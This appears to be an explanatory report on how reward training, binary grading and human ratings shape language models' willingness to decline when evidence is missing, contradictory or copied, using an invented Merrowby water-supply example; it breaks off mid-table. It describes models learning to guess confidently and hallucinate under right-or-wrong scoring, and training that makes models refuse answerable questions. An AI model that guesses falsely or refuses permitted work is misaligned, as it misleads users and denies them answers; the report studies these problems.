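# Training language models to recognise missing, contradictory and unreliable evidence

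## How language models are trained, and what it means for evidence to be insufficient

A language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting it, one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and many people now use them to answer questions by searching the web and summarising the results. Often the results do not settle the question, a state called *evidential insufficiency*. The decisive document may be missing, two good documents may disagree, a figure may be impossible, or a dozen pages may repeat one claim. To handle this well, a model must be able to decline to answer, and to examine where a claim comes from and whether it holds up. The usual way of training language models does not directly teach either ability.

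### From text prediction to an answer key

Training begins with a large body of text, cut into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that came next in the text gets a higher probability. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), a paper on combining this stage with later ones, gives the standard formula, in which the model should maximise the sum of log P(x_t | x_0, …, x_{t−1}) over every position t in a text. No term in that sum depends on whether the text is true, so a false sentence that appears often in the training text counts as much as a true one.

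The result is a program that continues text but does not yet answer questions. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may well produce "What is the capital of Germany?", because quiz questions tend to come in lists. The example is from *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), an engineer's book about training runs that went wrong.

*Post-training* is everything developers do after this stage to shape how the model responds, and it is short by comparison. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the full recipe for a family of open models, which were trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text in the first stage. The larger model took about 56 days to train, with about 47 days spent on text prediction and 9 on post-training.

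Post-training usually starts with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which developers collect questions with good responses and train the model to imitate the responses. This teaches the form of a response very well, but is less good at teaching the model when to take each action. Verma fine-tuned a model on thousands of examples in which a person searched, found the results thin, searched again with a better query and only then answered. On a real question, the model ran one search, got mediocre results and answered anyway. This is one engineer's anecdote and includes no failure rate, but a plausible explanation is that the examples showed what a second search looks like but could not cover every situation that calls for one.

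The next stage of training often uses human preferences. People compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict their choices, and its scores are used to train the first model. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes this as the way to capture subjective qualities. The scores are therefore only as good as the raters' preferences and the reward model's predictions of them. If raters prefer a confident answer to an accurate account of what the documents leave unanswered, the training will favour confidence.

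When a question has a known answer, developers can replace the human judge with a program that compares the model's final answer with an answer key and returns 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. This score is an *outcome reward*, meaning that it depends only on the final answer and not on how the model reached it. Verma points out that flattery can't raise such a score, but the program can still check the wrong thing. In one of Verma's runs, the training score stayed at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

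### How GRPO turns scores into training

*Reinforcement learning* is the general name for training on a model's own scored attempts. A widely used method is *group relative policy optimisation*, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced in work on mathematical reasoning. A score by itself gives little guidance, since a 1 on an easy question is no achievement. Older methods trained a second large network to estimate what score to expect. GRPO samples several responses to the same question and compares them with one another. The *advantage* of response i, which sets the direction and strength of the push it receives, is

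A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's scores) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores.

Suppose a model answers a question four times and scores 1, 0, 0, 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training makes the tokens of the two correct responses more likely and those of the two wrong ones less likely, with a limit on how much one step can change the model. If only the first response is correct, the mean drops to 0.25 and the standard deviation to about 0.43, so the advantages become +1.73 for the correct response and −0.58 for each of the others. A response that declined to answer would get the same −0.58 as a wrong guess.

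When all four responses score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. GRPO also can only strengthen responses that the model already sometimes produces. *DeepSeekMath* contains some evidence of this. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on a set of competition problems from 46.8% to 51.7% and made the most common answer among many samples right more often, but it did not raise the chance that at least one sample was right. So if a model never declines, GRPO cannot teach it to, even with a reward that favours declining. Developers first have to train the model to decline some other way, usually with fine-tuning examples.

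### Retrieval and search agents

A model that answers from memory can use only what it learned in training. With *retrieval*, a separate program fetches passages that look relevant and gives them to the model along with the question. A *search agent* runs the search itself. *Agentic-R* (2026) describes the usual loop. The agent writes out some reasoning about what is still missing, issues a query, and reads the passages that come back. It repeats these steps until it judges the information sufficient, then answers.

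Developers now often train search agents by reinforcement learning, scoring the final answer. In the search loop as described, the agent judges whether it has enough evidence, but it can finish only by answering. *SAAS* (2026), a study of agents that search too much, gives a typical prompt for its experiments. The prompt tells the model that it can search if it lacks some knowledge and answer if it needs nothing further. It gives no option for when searching does not help.

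### One question, five sets of documents

Take an invented question about an invented town: what share of households in Merrowby had piped water in 1951?

In the simplest case, the agent finds the census table for that year, which lists 640 households, 412 of them with piped water. A good response gives the figure, 64%, and cites the table. The table is *primary evidence*, the record that establishes the answer. Declining to answer here would be a *false refusal*, and training a model to decline more often always risks more false refusals.

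Without the table, the model has only a history of the waterworks, a map of the mains and a council minute about water charges. All three are on topic, but none includes a count of households. A good response declines to give a share and explains that a count of homes with and without a supply is missing. It can still include what the documents do establish, such as the year the mains reached the high street. An agent with searches left should look for the census.

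Next, suppose the agent has the census table, which gives 64%, and a report by the county medical officer for the same year, which gives 78%. Both offices were in a position to know. A good response gives both figures, attributes each, and states that the documents don't show which is right. It might suggest that the medical officer counted shared taps, as long as it labels this as a guess. Averaging the figures to get 71% would be the worst choice, because no document supports that number.

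A fourth search returns five web pages, from a tourist board, an estate agent, two local-history blogs and an online encyclopaedia. All five give 80%, and all took the number from a 1998 newspaper feature that gives no source. The pages share a single *evidence root*, the original source from which documents take a claim, so their agreement adds no evidence beyond the newspaper feature. A good response attributes the 80% to the newspaper, notes that the origin of the figure is unknown, and looks for a better source. The 80% is weakly supported because the feature gives no source, not because the pages copied it. If they had copied the census table instead, their figure of 64% would be as reliable as the table.

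Finally, suppose the only document is a report on a survey of 40 households, which puts the share at 64.4%, plus or minus 0.2 percentage points. Each household is 2.5% of the sample, so the survey could have found 62.5% or 65% but not 64.4%. A random sample of 40 would also have a margin of error of around 15 points either way. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), a study of how models evaluate sources, uses the same kind of flaw, an impossibly narrow confidence interval (the range that should contain the true value). A good response explains why the figure cannot have come from the survey as described and does not base an answer on it. But the true share happens to be 64%, so a model that repeated the flawed statistic would match an answer key based on the census and receive the full reward.

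Evidence is insufficient when the available information does not settle a question, because something is missing, contradictory, defective or merely repeated.

### Three things that look like insufficient evidence

Whether evidence is insufficient depends on the question and the documents, so it is the same for every reader. A model's *ignorance* is a gap in what that model has learned. A small model may not have learned the capital of Mongolia, though any atlas has it, and the remedy is to look it up or use a better model. Conversely, a model might have learned the 64% from the Merrowby census table in training, while the documents in front of it lack the figure. It could then reasonably answer, if it made clear that the number came from memory.

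The problem with an *ambiguous question* is its wording. Nobody can state the population of Springfield without knowing which Springfield is meant, so the model should ask. A *safety refusal* is based on the risk of harm, not on the state of the evidence. A model may have excellent sources on how to make a nerve agent and still decline to explain it, so a high rate of safety refusals doesn't show that the model is careful about evidence.

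*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on declining to answer, sorts the reasons for declining in a similar way. Its three criteria are whether the query is answerable, whether the model is confident enough in its response, and whether the query and response fit human values. Under this scheme, a complete failure on any one of them is enough for the system to decline outright. But the survey groups ambiguity, insufficient context and conflicting knowledge together under the query. That is too coarse for this report, because an ambiguous question calls for asking the user what they meant, while a missing document calls for another search.

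Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* that a model wastes an opportunity when it answers "I don't know" to a problem it could have fixed. They built a test of 650 cases in which the problem is a missing document, the model's limited ability or an ambiguous question. The model has to choose between searching, reasoning for longer and asking the user. The best of six models, all now old, chose correctly in 55% of cases. Treating every question as ambiguous would have scored about 38%, and some of the models came close to doing that. GPT-4o recognised 76% of the ambiguous questions but only 19% of the cases with a missing document. A model that makes this mistake might receive a clear request for a yoga class in New York, see a stray document about classes in London, and ask whether the user meant London.

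### Abstention and source criticism

Wen and colleagues define *abstention* as the refusal to answer a query, which can be full ("I don't know") or partial ("I can't answer, but I suppose it might be…"). Their definition also includes refusals for safety reasons. A narrower definition is more useful for questions of evidence, where abstention means declining to give an answer and, ideally, saying what is missing.

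Abstention is easy to fake. A model that replied "the documents do not settle this" to every question would reach an acceptable verdict on four of the five Merrowby cases without reading any of the documents. It would lack *source criticism*, which means examining who made a claim, how they could know it, whether it is independent of other claims and whether it is internally consistent. A model good at source criticism will often still answer. In the case of the five web pages, it can report the 80% as one newspaper's unexplained figure.

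People do something like historians' source criticism all the time. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue that humans have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation from others, and they distinguish two kinds. Through vigilance towards the *source*, people judge whether a speaker is competent (has real information) and benevolent (is willing to share it honestly). Through vigilance towards the *content*, they judge whether a claim is believable whoever makes it, mostly by checking it against what they already believe. If you believe Gil is a doctor and Lucy tells you that he is 22, you must either trust Lucy less or drop your belief about Gil, because medical training takes too long for both to be true. The paper reviews evidence that three-year-olds already prefer informants who have been accurate before. Vigilance is the opposite of blind trust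 rather than a general suspicion of others, and it is largely what allows people to trust one another.

The problem with the survey of 40 households is its content, which a reader can see without knowing who ran it. The newspaper's figure of 80% is possible, but it has no source. The five web pages also raise the question of how sources relate to one another, which a reader would miss by judging each source separately.

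A reader who gets only a model's answer will struggle to do any of this. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) argues this in Sperber's terms. A listener can consider a human speaker's interests, reputation and past record, and can trace a claim back to whoever first made it. A language model "severs that chain", so the reader must judge the content itself, which they may not be able to do. The argument fits a bare chatbot answer better than it fits a search agent, which can link to its pages, although those links help little in tracing a claim if they lead to five copies of one newspaper story.

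### What a ready answer does to people

Experimental evidence suggests that readers do not compensate for this themselves. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with a total of 3,132 participants. Everyone got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some participants could also see answers from a language model. The researchers chose details that this model nearly always got wrong, so that relying on it could not be explained as sensible delegation.

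In the first experiment, participants without the model declined 36% of the questions, and those with access to it declined 6%. In a repeat that used stored answers to rule out technical failures, the rates were 44% and 3%. With no money at stake, participants with access were right 9.2% of the time, compared with 27.5% for those without. Some participants with access must have given up correct answers for the model's wrong ones. In the one experiment that measured confidence, those with access were also far more confident, averaging 75.9 out of 100, compared with 29.6 for those without.

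Financial incentives helped a little. In three of the experiments, some participants earned ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. With the model available, they were right more often than participants who had no money at stake, and they asked for advice less often where it was optional. But participants with access to the model still rarely declined. When the screen repeated the stakes before every question, they declined 8% of the time, compared with 41% of the time for those without access. When the advice appeared without being requested, the rates were 7% and 39%.

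These results come from one narrow kind of question and very small sums, and the advice was wrong by design. Newer models fairly often got most of the six questions right, and it is unclear whether people stop declining to answer to the same degree when the advice is usually good. None of the experiments included a model that itself declined to answer. Participants given such a model would have been in roughly the same position as the group without AI, so at least some of the caution would probably return, but this is an untested guess.

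## Why right-or-wrong scoring makes guessing the best policy

A model that declined to answer more often might restore some of the caution that people lose when they are shown an answer, but on most tests it would score worse than a model that guessed. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this is a main reason why *hallucinations*, plausible false statements that a model presents with confidence, persist. They compare models to students taking an exam that gives no marks for a blank answer. When they told DeepSeek-V3 to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew it, the model gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

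False answers start earlier, when the model learns to predict text. A birthday follows no pattern, so a model that has never seen it can only produce a date that looks plausible. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues prove that the rate of false answers after this stage is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least roughly 20% wrong, even if the training text contains no errors. Post-training could then teach the model to admit what it doesn't know, and right-or-wrong scoring may explain why this often fails.

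Models can abstain when uncertain, which is how OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, answers the claim that hallucination is inevitable. A program with a fixed list of answers that says "I don't know" to everything else never hallucinates, although it isn't much use. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* that hallucination is mathematically inevitable, which would mean no scoring rule could solve the problem. One of their proofs takes a list of all models and builds a set of correct answers that differs from the first model's output on the first input, the second model's output on the second input, and so on, so that every model is wrong somewhere. But this proof counts any output other than the correct answer as a hallucination, including "I don't know". The theorem therefore limits how many questions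 a model can answer correctly, and has little bearing on how often it must answer falsely.

### Why declining never pays

A *grader* gives each response a score. Kalai and colleagues call it *binary* if every response scores 0 or 1, at least one possible response scores 1, and every abstention scores 0. The model doesn't know which response is correct, but it has beliefs about which ones are likely to be. Whatever those beliefs are, the response with the highest expected score is never an abstention. The proof takes two lines:

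1. An abstention scores 0 for certain.
2. The possible responses are finite in number and at least one scores 1, so some response has a probability p > 0 of scoring 1, and its expected score is p, which is more than 0.

Even guessing a random birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores higher on average than answering "I don't know". The proof requires every abstention to score 0, so it doesn't cover tests where "the documents do not say" is the correct answer to some questions.

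In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of the argument published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested two older OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The model o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and declined the rest. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined 63.2%. On accuracy alone, o4-mini is the better model, even though it made nearly four times as many errors. When the prompt told both models to guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini had scored lower because it declined more questions, not because it knew less.

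### What the popular benchmarks reward

To see how common binary grading is, Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks that influential leaderboards used in mid-2025. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They included GPQA and MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice exams), MATH (competition problems), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields).

The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades responses to real user chats on a ten-point scale. The grading instructions assign 3 or 4 points to a response that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair one with factual errors or hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score below a false answer. Several of the other nine also use language models as graders, and these sometimes accept wrong answers, which slightly increases the advantage of guessing.

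Humanity's Last Exam also reports *calibration error*, the gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues point out that this doesn't measure hallucination. A model that answered every question wrongly but stated 0% confidence each time would have no calibration error.

Ten benchmarks is a small sample, but the argument depends more on whether benchmark scores shape training. Kalai and colleagues say that developers use these scores to choose their data, architectures and algorithms. That is plausible, but they don't measure it, and their own example is partial evidence against it, because OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though the model declined to answer most SimpleQA questions.

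The link is much tighter in reinforcement learning with an outcome reward, where a binary grader directly supplies the training signal. With GRPO, the pressure to guess is strongest on questions where the model has a fair chance of being right by luck or partial knowledge, because GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group of responses. If a model guesses the same person's birthday at random eight times, all eight guesses will be wrong about 98% of the time, and the model will learn nothing from them. But if its guesses are right 30% of the time, most groups will include a correct answer, and training will then discourage any response that declined to answer, along with the wrong guesses.

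### A penalty that makes declining worthwhile

The obvious repair is to make a wrong answer cost more than no answer. Kalai and colleagues propose 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. If a model's answer has probability p of being right, the expected score of giving it is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Multiplying by 1 − t, which is positive, gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t = p − t. Answering therefore beats declining exactly when p is greater than t.

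With t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The 2025 paper mistakenly gives 2.) A guess with a 30% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.3 under binary grading, but 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 with the penalty, so the model should decline to answer.

A developer can also start from the penalty, λ. Declining always scores 0, so answering has the higher expected score when p − (1 − p)λ > 0. This rearranges to p(1 + λ) > λ, so the threshold is λ/(1 + λ). A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. The table shows the expected score of an answer under four penalties.

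| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The same penalty changes what a model learns under GRPO. Suppose a model samples four responses to a question, of which one is right, two are wrong and one declines. Under binary scoring, declining gets the same advantage as a wrong guess, −0.58. With a penalty of 3, the scores become 1, −3, −3 and 0, and the advantages become +1.26 for the right answer, −0.98 for each wrong one and +0.70 for declining, so training would make declining more likely on this question.

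Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea. The American SAT once had them, as have several Indian entrance exams. Kalai and colleagues extend the idea by proposing to state the penalty in the prompt and to use it in mainstream benchmarks, instead of creating more specialised tests of hallucination. They want the penalty in the prompt because the right one depends on the use. For example, an invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than an invented weight limit for a lift. A single model can adapt to different penalties if the prompt states them, but if they are hidden, models that guess less will do best under some penalties and models that guess more will do best under others.

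In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues tested whether the new scoring would change which methods look worth adopting. They had Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answer each SimpleQA question twice, compare the answers and decline if they disagreed. This check lowered ordinary accuracy for all four models, with Gemini's score falling from 0.71 to 0.61. When the prompt stated a rule equivalent to a penalty of 1, the check raised all four models' scores, including Gemini's from 0.46 to 0.55 and GPT-5's from 0.18 to 0.30.

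The models also declined more often as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by declining every question.

### Which benchmarks had changed by late 2026

The clearest case of adoption is *AA-Omniscience* (2025), by Jackson, Keating and colleagues at the testing company Artificial Analysis. It cites Kalai's argument, and its main score subtracts wrong answers from right ones with no deduction for declining. This is a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, so guessing raises the expected score only when the guess has more than a 50% chance of being right. The original test had 6,000 hard questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. At its launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right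 one.

Scoring of this kind changes which model comes first. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revision from October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Its net score is 46, which implies that it gets about 22% of the questions wrong. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, at 54. It gives a wrong answer to only 11% of the questions it doesn't get right, which works out at about 59% right and 5% wrong overall. With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, Gemini's lead would grow from 8 points to more than 40. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding* reported a similar result in the spring, when GPT-5.5 answered more questions correctly than its rivals but came third on net score.

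Developers have started to use the measure. Kalai and colleagues note that Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 includes a net score with the same penalty of 1.

The change is smaller in broader rankings. Artificial Analysis combines nine evaluations into a widely used Intelligence Index, and Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* lists their weights. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the index, and avoiding hallucination on the same test counts for 5%. That 5% is enough to discourage weak guesses on the test. If a model answers 60% of the questions correctly, answers 10% incorrectly and declines 30%, guessing on one more question raises its expected index score only if the guess has more than about a 65% chance of being right.

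But Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* shows that HLE-Diamond, a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam which carries another 10% of the weight, still gives credit only for correct answers. Most of the remaining weight is on coding, science and office tasks, which are usually scored on whether the work succeeds.

Artificial Analysis also runs a legal benchmark, outside the index, with a harsher rule. A document that contains a material hallucination, such as an invented case or clause, gets no credit even if it meets every other requirement. An agent may therefore score better by leaving out a doubtful detail. But an agent that handed in nothing would presumably also get no credit, so the rule gives it no reason to decline the whole task.

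### Whether models can follow the rule

To benefit from a stated threshold, a model has to estimate its own chance of being right and compare it with the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this on 12 versions of four small open models, using 1,000 trivia questions. With the threshold at 0.75, all 12 scored worse than they would have by declining every question.

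On half of the questions, Moon also added a line telling the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain". At the same threshold, this raised the average rate of declining from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the stricter threshold made the models decline slightly *less* often. The jump to 91% was mostly an effect of the wording, though a developer who saw only that figure might attribute it to the risk of a wrong answer.

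Moon also gave the models the probability that their own answer was correct, so they only had to compare two numbers. Their decisions still barely depended on the threshold, so poor self-knowledge isn't the whole explanation. Models seem to make some use of their own uncertainty. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Google's Gemma 27B tended to decline to answer when its confidence was below about 39%, without being told to. When the researchers stated a threshold, confidence had too little influence. A one-point rise in confidence offset only about a 0.66-point rise in the threshold.

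A developer can instead apply the threshold outside the model. Moon asked each model whether its answer was correct, used questions with known answers to turn its response into a probability, and kept the answer only if that probability exceeded the threshold. The models answered 46% of the questions at a threshold of 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. This method clearly beat the "I abstain" line at 0.5. But when Moon fitted the probabilities on one set of trivia questions and used them on another, the method could do worse than declining every question, so a developer would need fresh labelled examples for each kind of question.

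Fine-tuning gave mixed results. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer or decline at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. It then answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at the more lenient 0.3, which it had not seen in training. Adding the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words" raised the share it answered at 0.75 from 1% to over 90%. The same training worked better on a second model. These models are all small, and the larger models in Kalai's experiment at least changed their behaviour in the right direction.

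A penalty in the training reward avoids part of this difficulty, because the model doesn't have to read a rule and apply it. Moon cites work by Mohamadi and colleagues in which models each trained for one fixed penalty did better at high penalties than an external threshold did, while a single model meant to adapt to the stated penalty responded only weakly to it. Training can also make a model abstain too often. In work by Che and colleagues, which Moon also cites, reinforcement learning with an option to abstain could produce a model that always abstained, which would wrongly refuse every question it could have answered.

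### A confident model with a bad source

Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess. When a search fails to settle a question, a binary grader still gives the model some chance of a point for guessing and no chance of one for declining to answer, as Kalai and colleagues note. A penalty for wrong answers fixes this, but only if the model uses its estimate of its chance of being right to decide whether to answer, and the threshold rule doesn't test whether that estimate rests on good evidence.

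Suppose a search agent finds the five web pages that put piped water coverage in Merrowby at 80%. It takes their agreement as strong evidence and estimates a 95% chance that the figure is right. With a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, its expected score is 0.95 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.80, so it should answer. It then loses 3 points, because the census gives 64%. The agent applied the threshold rule correctly, but it mistakenly counted five copies of one newspaper story as five pieces of evidence.

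Repeated 3-point losses should in principle teach the agent to put less trust in pages that merely agree with each other. This requires training questions that include copied or defective sources, and an answer key based on better evidence than those sources. If whoever wrote the key took the 80% from the online encyclopaedia, an agent that found the census and answered 64% would lose 3 points. The penalty also wouldn't teach the agent to distrust the flawed survey, because the survey's figure happens to match a correct key.

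Kalai and colleagues accept that right, wrong and "I don't know" are too few categories, since a response can also contain a hedge or a question, or omit a doubtful detail. This limitation matters most when good sources conflict, as the census and the medical officer do. A grader using these three categories might mark a response that gives both figures as right because it includes the figure in the answer key, as wrong because it also includes another, or as "I don't know" because it gives no single answer.

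## What reward training and human ratings did to models' willingness to refuse

If models are never rewarded for refusing, reward training should make them refuse less. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) tested this with mathematics problems that no longer contained enough information to solve. Reinforcement learning that scored answers against a key brought the refusal rate on these problems close to zero. When the training included a small share of such problems, three of four models refused most of them.

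### Making a solvable problem unanswerable

In one of the problems, someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard, beginning with 1, and erases one of them. The rest average 35 7/17, so the list must have run from 1 to 69, and the erased number is 7. The altered version omits the words "beginning with 1", so four lists fit, and the erased number could be 7, 21, 37 or 40. A model that Shi and colleagues had trained with an answer key assumed without justification that the list had 18 numbers, and answered 37.

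The researchers produced unanswerable problems in bulk by having OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite items from DeepScaleR, a collection of about 40,000 competition problems. o3-mini could delete a key condition, make one vague (replacing the numbers from 1 to 2015 with "some positive integers"), add an unrealistic condition, ask about something the problem never mentions, or remove the question itself. It could also leave a problem unchanged, because some changes are too easy to spot, such as making a clock show 25:15. Two of the researchers checked a sample and judged about 87% of the rewrites correct. A faulty rewrite that is still solvable trains a model to refuse a problem it could answer.

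### Refusal before and after training

Shi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, but in the standard run every training problem had an answer, so that reply was never rewarded. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused only 30% of a separate set of unanswerable word problems. Afterwards it refused 8%, and the other three models refused 1% or less.

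*AbstentionBench* (2025), a test built from 20 sets of questions, gives independent support. It includes results for Tülu 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of post-training. Fine-tuning on examples and then on preferences mostly increased how often the models declined to answer, while later reinforcement learning with checkable answers reduced it. On questions with missing context, however, the rate had already dropped sharply during fine-tuning on examples, perhaps because few of those examples lacked context. Two models with extra training in long reasoning also declined to answer less often than the models they came from. Their reasoning often included doubts that were missing from their final answers.

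### Adding problems that have no answer

In the repaired version of the training, Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the problems with unanswerable ones. Answering "I don't know" earned 1 point on those and 0 on solvable problems. The table compares each model after standard training and after training on this mixture.

| Model | Refusal of unanswerable word problems | Accuracy on MATH-500 | Accuracy on a 2023 school competition |
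|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 70% → 70% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 72% → 72% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 43% → 40% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 70% → 70% | 57% → 47% |

All four models lost accuracy on the school competition, though its larger losses are uncertain because it has only 40 questions. The smallest model lost accuracy and still hardly refused anything. It refused around 90% of unanswerable problems only when they made up 30% of the training mixture. Larger shares also reduced accuracy more. With half of the problems unanswerable, Llama's average accuracy on solvable ones fell from about 36% to 25%.

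The training used only mathematics, but it also changed how the models handled factual questions. On a set made up entirely of unanswerable questions, such as where all aliens are located, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from refusing 9% to refusing 99%. Shi and colleagues go too far in taking this as evidence that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge, because a model that refused every factual question would have scored 100%. The accuracy figures rule out blanket refusal in mathematics, but the experiment had no equivalent check for facts.

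Training models to abstain can make them refuse answerable questions. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tests when models given retrieved documents decline to answer, and it includes three models already fine-tuned to abstain. Two of them, versions of Trust-Align with 3 and 7 billion parameters, correctly declined nearly 90% of the unanswerable questions, up from 36% and 57% before fine-tuning. But they attempted only about 43% of the answerable ones, and the smaller model's answer accuracy fell from 49.1% to 22.7%.

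The reward also doesn't depend on why a model refuses. On the blackboard problem, the model from the repaired training correctly replied "I don't know", but it reasoned that infinitely many lists fit, when only four do. *Abstain-R1* (2026) tries to fix this by giving a model a base reward for declining an unanswerable question in the right format, and more if its explanation of the problem matches a reference explanation.

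### How people and reward models score doubt

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examines the human comparisons used to train a public reward model and finds that raters slightly preferred plain statements to both hedges such as "I think" and emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain". Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the responses that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. This gap is small, and some hedged responses may have lost because they were worse in other ways.

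But people read plain statements as confident. In an experiment in the same paper, 25 participants saw the opening words of an AI's reply to a hard trivia question and chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer. They relied on plain openings nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones. When the opening was hedged, they looked up the answer around 90% of the time. A mild dislike of hedging is therefore enough to make models sound surer than they should, even if nobody rewards emphatic answers.

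Reward models can turn this mild dislike into a strong one. The public reward model gave plain openings an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) reports a similar bias. Reward models gave the same response a higher score when researchers attached a higher confidence score to it, whether raters had chosen or rejected the response.

Newer reward models still favour confident wording over hedged wording. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the leader of a major ranking. They compared the scores for the same answer when it began "The answer is…" and when it began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…". All five models scored the direct version higher when the answer was wrong. When the researchers hedged only the correct answer, the models' accuracy at scoring it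 above a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

Fein and colleagues reduced this bias without collecting new ratings. They found a direction in each reward model's activations that separated hedged answers from direct ones, and removed it. Each model then scored direct answers higher on questions where it could already distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, and hedged answers higher where it couldn't.

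The evidence is less clear on how much of the bias reaches finished models. *Relying on the Unreliable* found that older GPT and Llama models used more hedges than emphatic phrases before training on human feedback and fewer afterwards. In the Tülu family, however, preference training mostly made models refuse more often. A plausible explanation is that preference data can teach a model to refuse some obviously unanswerable questions while discouraging it from expressing doubt in the answers it does give.

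### Votes for citations that support nothing

Human raters may not use citations to spot weak claims that are stated confidently. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people who asked a question and picked the better of two responses from anonymous search models. Responses with more citations tended to win. Citing Wikipedia was associated with losing slightly more often, and citing social media with winning.

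The researchers used a language model to check whether each cited page in about 800 conversations supported the claim next to it. They then estimated how strongly each type of citation was associated with winning. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, so users barely distinguished between them. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

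These correlations don't prove that adding an irrelevant link wins votes. Users also preferred longer responses, and a thorough response may contain both more useful material and more irrelevant links. A reward model trained on these votes could still learn the association, whatever its cause. Miroyan and colleagues suggest training reward models on this kind of data, possibly combined with separate checks of whether citations support the claims they are attached to.

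Such checks would catch irrelevant links, but not links to several pages that repeat the same source. In the Merrowby example, a response could cite all five web pages for the figure of 80%, and each page does give that figure. A response that traced the five pages to one newspaper feature might have a single link, and would probably look less well supported to a voter in a hurry.

### Paying for "I don't know"

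Developers can also change the reward itself. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. They trained two models with GRPO on one set of factual questions, then tested them on that set and three others. For comparison, they trained the same models with a reward that also gave −1 for declining. The table shows averages over the four tests.

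| Model and setting | Correct, declining scores −1 | Correct, declining scores 0 | Wrong, declining scores −1 | Wrong, declining scores 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no documents | 28.6% | 18.6% | 70.6% | 12.9% |
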